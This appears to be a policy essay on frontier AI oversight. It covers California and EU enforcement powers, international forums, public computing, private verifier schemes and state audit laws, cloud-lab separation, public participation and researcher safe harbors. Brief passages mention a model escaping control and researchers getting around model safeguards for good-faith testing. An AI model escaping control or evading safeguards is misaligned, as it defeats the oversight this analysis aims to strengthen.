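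The legislature returns on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged stronger rules, but he did not mention the cap on self-improvement when he welcomed the report. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. A two-thirds vote could bring it into force immediately, and a simple majority in a special session could do so about three months after the session ends.

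If California's government had the power to order a shutdown, its decisions would affect users everywhere, most of whom cannot vote in the state. Those users might still prefer an elected governor to a company board, but they would have no more say over the governor than over the board.

### The European AI Office

The EU already has most of the powers that Congress is debating. Its AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of overseeing general-purpose models, which the Commission does through its AI Office.

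Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep and any further information needed to judge its compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

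If the office finds a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a model trained with fewer operations because of its capabilities, which avoids part of California's problem.

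The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It therefore had no enforceable right to evaluate a model when it was negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos in spring 2026. Such a right would only partly have helped, because ENISA wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in European networks. The AI Office can inspect a model to check compliance or investigate a risk, but Articles 91 and 92 do not entitle anyone to use a model for ENISA's purpose.

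Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the office has used its new powers, because the Act does not require it to announce a request for information. The office may also get results through informal talks. The powers are therefore hard to judge after four months, and a rights group cannot tell whether the office is pressing a lab or leaving it alone. The office could be required to publish the number of requests and evaluations each year, which would reveal few secrets.

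The European model gives regulators a legal right of access, so they don't depend on an invitation from the lab. It does not require approval before release, and a company can respond by keeping its strongest model out of Europe. Staffing also limits the model. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but many of them worked on research, industrial policy and other subjects.

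### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025. The dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and is to meet again in New York in 2027. It includes governments such as Kenya's, which had no seat at the White House lunch. But it cannot give companies orders or require its members to pass laws. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The United States opposed the panel's appointment.

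Britain has proposed a second forum. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most leading labs are based, but G20 agreements are political promises. A government that broke the compact would risk only embarrassment and pressure from other members.

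Either effort could become binding if governments turned it into a treaty or national law. International nuclear inspectors can enter a power plant because its government has accepted inspections by treaty. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain could therefore ask other countries to support independent checks before its own law requires them.

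### Publicly owned computing power

A government that owns the computers does not need a cloud provider to report what is running on them. The table shows roughly how long a large training run would take on existing public machines. As in the earlier example, the estimates assume 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40 percent utilization, with the whole machine working on one model.

| Computer | Chips | Days for 10^25 operations | Days for 10^26 operations |
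| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol, UK | 5,448 | 53 | 531 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 27 | 269 |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 | 12 | 121 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 3 | 29 |
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis, as of 2025 (private) | About 200,000 | 1 | 14 |

JUPITER could therefore complete a run of 10^26 operations in four months, but only if the climate scientists, physicists and others who share it had no access during that time. The Swiss researchers who trained the open model Apertus on Alps used much less compute. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which a model learns. For the largest Apertus model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of 10^26.

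Public authorities are less far behind the labs in hardware than they appear, since a frontier model can take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They may be further behind in knowledge. A public team without the labs' secret algorithms would need more computing power to reach the same result. It would also need chips for the many experiments that precede a final training run.

Public machines are more immediately useful for testing finished models than for training new ones, because testing generally takes much less computing power. A university group could study an open-weight model without asking a lab or renting from a cloud company that owns shares in one. Public officials or a scientific committee would decide who got time on the machine, and could publish their criteria and hear appeals. This would reduce the exclusion of independent researchers but give the government no authority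 over what Anthropic or OpenAI does in private data centers. Public ownership can also be partial, as in the Commission's planned gigafactories, which would be partnerships with companies that may want a say in who uses them.

### Are there enough experts?

A regulator cannot meaningfully approve a model it does not know how to test. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a federal review requirement would bind only as far as the Commerce Department's testing center had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Washington Examiner essay *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* goes further, arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet. It proposes licensing private verifiers to attract money and talent to the problem.

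Private verifiers would draw on the same small pool of people, though. Wiblin, who wants California to use them, concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth. Josh Gottheimer, the House Democrat who introduced the bill for security reviews, says outside testers lack the necessary security clearances. Governments and labs also compete for staff. Among the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI.

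The problem is more manageable because there are few labs. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five in June 2026 and thought that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. Britain's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff, so a government can recruit testers if it pays for them. The lack of settled tests is harder to solve, and it undermines private certificates as much as public ones.

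### Can a public authority move fast enough?

Congress has been slow so far. Saxena reports that eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for themselves, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

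President Trump could also veto a bill. He has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats have 56 and at least 259, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Transformer reports that most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after becoming law, so if it became law in March 2027, much of it would begin in September 2028.

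Once an agency has its powers, it can act much faster than the legislature that created it, but a slow review could still delay a useful model. Gottheimer's bill addresses this by letting the lab go ahead once the deadline passes, but an understaffed agency would then let through models it had no time to examine. A better rule might let the agency extend the deadline if it identifies a specific danger, and let a court end the delay.

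### Could a government abuse the power?

An official who can block a model can use that power to punish a company for its politics or protect a favored rival. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does little to ease this concern, because it has the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary and does not mention a Senate vote.

But the government already uses such power without an AI statute, as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed. Refusing to pass one would not take that power away. A statute could specify what officials must prove, how long an order lasts and who reviews it. It could also give companies the ordinary right to challenge an agency in court, which export-control law largely removes.

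Anthropic has drafted a bill that would put unusually tight limits on the government's power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Commerce would have found it very hard to meet that test with the evidence it had against Fable 5 in June.

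Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. That seems right, and limits on an agency's power are partly meant to make it harder to use. But Anthropic, a company that would have to obey the law, has set this limit too strictly. An agency with strong but incomplete evidence of a catastrophic danger might have to wait for a judge while customers used the model. Congress could instead let the agency act at once and require it to persuade a judge within days, which would protect the public during the emergency and limit how long an official could use the power for other ends.

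## Keeping intermediaries under stricter terms

A government that lacks the experts or the votes to build a new regulator can leave oversight with companies but set stricter terms. It can license the inspectors, forbid cloud providers from owning part of a lab, or give outsiders a legal right to something they now have to ask for. Other industries have tried most of these ideas, but hardly anyone has tried them on frontier AI.

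### Licensed private verifiers

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a trade. A lab accepts inspection by a private body, and in return its customers' victims cannot sue it. The scheme has five steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission. Some members come from technical agencies, and Congress and the president appoint the rest.
2. The commission licenses several private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of industry.
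3. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A lab may choose one of the bodies, which then audits it every year.
4. A certified lab is protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, when someone misuses its model. The protection lapses if the lab was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. A body can withdraw a lab's certificate. The commission can withdraw the body's license, and then every lab it certified loses its protection.

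If a criminal used a certified lab's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not recover its losses from the lab, even if it proved that the lab could have prevented the attack with ordinary care. The hospital could still sue if the model escaped during a test by the lab and did the damage.

Ball defends this by comparing AI to the telephone. Someone cheated over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and an AI model has even more possible uses. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, and that judges and juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards for AI. These are fair criticisms of lawsuits, but the scheme offers the hospital no other source of compensation, and the criminal may be impossible to find. Ball also suggests weaker versions, in which the protection could end above $500 million in property damage,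 or courts could presume that the lab took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

Ball draws heavily on *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must hire a licensed private regulator but can choose which one and switch to another. Ball's scheme is optional, so a lab that expects few lawsuits has little reason to join.

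### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

If labs can choose their own verifier, they may all choose the most lenient one. Ball relies on the fifth step to prevent this, because a lab with a lax verifier could lose its protection if another of that verifier's clients has an accident.

Whether the threat works depends on how likely the lab thinks revocation is. Suppose a lax verifier saves a lab $30 million a year in testing and delays, and losing protection would cost it $2 billion. The lab gains from using the lax verifier unless the chance of revocation is above 1.5 percent a year ($30 million ÷ $2 billion), or about once in 67 years. The commission would rarely have to revoke a license, but labs would have to believe it was willing to.

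The commission might not enforce stricter terms on verifiers, because there are so few leading labs. If three of them used the same verifier, revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, including labs that had done nothing wrong. The commission would therefore have a strong reason to overlook the verifier's faults. It could limit how many leading labs each verifier may certify, but that would require more verifiers and therefore more experts. Assigning verifiers by lot would stop labs from shopping for a lenient one, but it would also end the competition over cost and methods that Ball wants.

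Another possible solution is to rely on insurers. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) describes how an insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings. Fire insurers supported the laboratory, and lenient tests would have cost them money because they paid for fire damage. Insurers that covered labs against victims' claims would have a similar reason to insist on strict AI verifiers. Ball's protection would remove many of those claims and with them much of the insurers' reason to do so.

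### What the states have enacted

California's SB 813 originally resembled Ball's scheme. In its March 2025 version, certification gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*, 2025). By May, certification gave only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The bill then stalled until January 2026.

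The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers labs much less. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and no lab has to hire a verifier. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how to designate verifiers and when to suspend them. A lab may pay its verifier, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the verifier will still want the lab to hire it again.

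Langenbucher expects the market to push labs towards using outside verifiers, even though the law leaves this optional. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach. From 2028 it will require the largest developers to have an annual audit by someone who shares no financial interest with them, but it has no license, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. The Korea Times doubts that many potential auditors are ready. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written plan but have not yet built knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluators have that knowledge, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research ties to the labs.

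Connecticut will run the first real trial, a pilot that BABL AI reports will begin in July 2027, while Virginia has only ordered a study. Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and a policy institute will evaluate the results, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Companies that pass get a seal of approval and some evidence to support them in lawsuits, according to Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that promotes this model. Fathom also sponsored California's bill, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the framework came out, so much of the case for verifiers comes from one organization.

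| State | Must labs hire an outside checker? | Does the state approve checkers? | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | No | Yes | Rules due by January 2028 |
| Connecticut | No | Yes, up to five | July 2027 |
| Illinois | Yes, every year | No | 2028 |
| Virginia | No | No | Study only |

A legislature could improve on both laws by combining Illinois' audit requirement with California's power to suspend auditors. It would then not need to offer labs protection from lawsuits as an incentive to take part, because audits would be mandatory. Fathom wants the federal FRONTIER Act, which would license verifiers nationally, to let the government require labs to fix problems well before an emergency (Fathom).

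### Separating clouds from models

A license does little about a cloud provider that owns part of the lab it is supposed to watch. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) drafts a federal bill to end such ties. Twelve months after it became law, a company that rents out computing infrastructure could no longer own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops or sells AI models. The two businesses could not share directors or staff. A cloud provider could still use AI to improve its own operations.

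The bill's definition of control mostly starts at 25 percent, and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic appear to be smaller than that. But a ban on any "beneficial interest" would presumably cover them.

Ramzanali cites six reasons Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, gives for such separations. Two bear directly on oversight: separation removes conflicts of interest and is simple to administer. An agency can much more easily check whether Amazon owns shares in a lab than whether those shares influenced a report.

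Congress has required this kind of separation before. In 1906 it barred railroads from carrying coal from their own mines, and it has long kept banks out of most other businesses. Ramzanali also quotes a claim that government cases seeking to split up IBM, AT&T and Microsoft helped innovation. But only AT&T was broken up, and none of the three cases tested whether separation makes a company a better inspector.

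The bill leaves a large gap because it exempts data centers that a company uses only for itself. Meta could keep training models on its own chips, and Google could perhaps sell its cloud business and do the same. Those labs would still report on themselves. The bill also goes well beyond oversight, since Microsoft would have to separate its cloud from its online office software. A regulator that wanted only impartial inspections could instead forbid providers to judge any lab in which they hold shares.

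### Equal treatment, notice and appeal

Ramzanali's bill would also require a provider to give similar customers the same access, prices and quality of service, even if it partly owns one of them. Google, for example, would not be allowed to put Anthropic, which it partly owns, ahead of a rival lab when chips are scarce. The bill would ban volume discounts, fees for moving data out, and the use of a customer's private data to guide the provider's other business decisions. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce it. Ramzanali cites several other antimonopoly writers who want similar rules, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, and Max von Thun and Claire Lavin of the Open Markets Institute.

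Equal treatment would help small customers that providers might otherwise refuse because checking them is too much trouble. But providers could then face penalties for wrongly refusing customers as well as for wrongly accepting them. The law could avoid this by protecting providers that carry out a specified check and record their reasons. The bill also bans cloud credits, the free computing time that providers use to attract new customers. This would weaken the largest providers' hold on start-ups, but some start-ups and university groups would lose computing they could not otherwise afford.

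The bill would require the Commerce Department to complete its 2024 draft rule on foreign customers within 90 days, but without the reports on large training runs. This is odd for anyone concerned with frontier AI, because the government would learn who the customers were but the rule would no longer cover what they were training.

The bill would require a provider to publish its policies on refusing service, but not to give customers notice or an appeal before cutting them off. Contracts may not protect customers much either. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over violent posts. Parler argued that its contract allowed 30 days to fix a breach, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service.

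A better rule would require the provider to give written reasons and allow the customer, say, 14 days to answer before cutting off service. In an emergency, the provider could act at once, and an outside reviewer would decide within three days whether the cut-off should continue. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms.

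Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can submit to outside review. Meta funds the board through a trust and must follow its rulings on individual posts, but not its policy recommendations. Rose (2026), who used to work at Meta, calls the board a "vital proof of concept" in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. The board can hear only a tiny fraction of the complaints it receives, but a cloud provider or lab with a few hundred refusals a year could hear everyone who asked.

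### Citizens' assemblies and company exercises

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly had 99 citizens and a chair. In 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted supported making abortion legal whatever the reason. The following year, voters removed the constitutional ban in a referendum, by 66 percent to 34.

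France's experience was less encouraging. In 2020, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and his government weakened many others. The French members depended largely on the president's promise, whereas Ireland's parliament and voters had a clear decision to make after the assembly finished.

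Rose lists several American efforts on AI, including an assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah, but names no policy that any of them changed. Rose also credits Taiwan's experiments with public participation for a rise in trust from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the start of the pandemic unusually well, so the experiments probably account for only part of the increase.

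Companies' own exercises have produced small but definite results. In a 2023 exercise run by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, about half of which overlapped with its own. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's rules and did about as well at language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

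That year Meta and Stanford University also reported on a forum in which 1,545 people from four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. Meta, too, decided what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor point out that labs tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow questions, and may leave out subjects that threaten their commercial aims.

An assembly could sensibly decide whose software a lab should help repair first, because that choice depends on values as well as engineering, but it cannot test whether a model is dangerous. A law could require the lab, within 60 days for example, to adopt the assembly's priorities or publish its reasons for refusing.

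### Sharing decisions with affected groups

Co-governance goes further by giving people outside government a share of the power to decide. The Harvard Law Review's *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025) identifies three features: participants hold some decision-making authority, help set the agenda, and meet regularly over months or years.

Its best example is Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents decided how to spend more than 10 percent of the city's budget. Over 14,000 of the city's 1.3 million people took part each year, in neighborhood meetings and in regional and thematic assemblies. They also monitored how the city carried out the previous year's budget. A study cited in the article found less corruption and capture. But the arrangement depended on political support, and the city suspended it in 2017.

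The article is much less specific about AI. It cites the 332 comments that a federal agency received in 2024 on models with downloadable weights, but commenting on a policy meets none of its three conditions. It also argues that AI affects everyone, which makes it hard to say who should take part.

The idea is easier to apply to a single decision, such as how to distribute Project Glasswing's $100 million in free use. If Anthropic had set aside a tenth of it, as Porto Alegre did with its budget, a panel of hospitals, small countries and local utilities could have allocated $10 million. Anthropic could still have rejected a recipient that failed its security checks. Large and well-organized groups might have taken most of this free use, so the panel would have needed a limit on what each member could receive.

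### Community benefit agreements

Local groups usually negotiate a community benefit agreement before the developer gets its permits. They agree to support the project, or at least not to oppose it, in return for binding promises from the developer.

In 2001 the developers of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center in Los Angeles signed an agreement with a coalition of neighborhood groups and unions. They promised local hiring, affordable housing and at least $1 million for parks, and set a goal of paying a living wage in 70 percent of the jobs. The agreement became a model for other American cities.

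A 2005 agreement for Brooklyn's Atlantic Yards project worked much less well. Some of the groups that signed it received money from the developer, and the developer never hired the independent monitor the agreement required. Residents who opposed the project had little reason to think the groups spoke for them.

A town negotiating over a data center should therefore choose the monitor itself and have the developer pay the monitor's fee into an account the developer does not control. The contract could cap noise and water use and set a payment for each breach, so residents would not have to prove their losses in court. The contract would also need to bind any later owner.

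### Protecting researchers and whistleblowers

Independent researchers often have to get around a model's safeguards to test them, which can break the lab's terms of use. The lab may then close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith research. Under a safe harbor, researchers would report a dangerous flaw privately and give the lab time to fix it before publishing.

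If a lab promises to protect good-faith researchers, it still decides who counts as one. The EU has a better model for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator approves researchers who want certain internal data, and the largest platforms must provide it. Researchers would need vetting under a similar law for frontier models, because criminals would also try to claim the protection, but a public body or a university could do it. In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

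Employees have gained somewhat more protection. California's SB 53 bars frontier labs from retaliating against staff responsible for managing safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 also includes whistleblower protections related to frontier models, according to BABL AI.

California's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October disputed what they were allowed to tell METR, and a law that protects reports to officials would not clearly have helped them. Legislators could add licensed auditors to the list. They would also need to protect trade secrets, perhaps by covering only information the auditor needed and was bound to keep confidential. Contractors need protection too, because California's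 provision covers only employees.

### Choosing remedies for one arrangement

Suppose a cloud company owns $20 billion of shares in a lab, judges whether the lab follows its safety rules, and decides which security firms may use the lab's restricted model. The company keeps its criteria secret, and a rejected firm cannot appeal.

| Remedy | Secret criteria | No appeal | Investor as inspector | Cost |
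| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the criteria | Cures it | No effect | No effect | Little money, but impostors can prepare better |
| Create an outside appeal panel | Helps, if it publishes its rulings | Cures it | No effect | $480,000 a year |
| Have a licensed verifier judge the lab | No effect | No effect | Mostly cures it | $7.5 million a year |
| Make the company sell its shares | No effect | No effect | Helps, but the lab is still a large customer | $1 billion once |
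| Hold a citizens' assembly on priorities | Helps, if the company must respond | No effect | No effect | $2 million each time |

The appeal figure assumes 120 appeals a year, each taking 20 hours at $200 an hour. The verifier employs 15 specialists at $500,000 each. The sale figure assumes the company must accept 5 percent less than the market price.

Publishing the criteria, creating the panel and hiring the verifier would together cost about $8 million a year and address all three defects. The forced sale would cost the company up to $1 billion, enough to fund that package for 125 years, and would address only part of one defect. The buyers of the shares would gain what the company lost, so the $1 billion is not a loss to society as a whole. Even so, a government that wants to separate clouds from labs should rely mainly on competition arguments, because it can get a more independent inspector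 for much less money.

The regulator should choose the verifier and pay it from a levy on labs. The cloud company would keep recording the lab's computing use, and the verifier would need a legal right to those records. Without that right, the cloud company, as an investor in the lab, could still decide what the verifier saw. These measures would also fail if no qualified verifier were available, which may happen in Illinois in 2028. In that case, the regulator could assess the lab directly, or let the cloud company continue assessing it for a fixed period and require the company to publish its findings.
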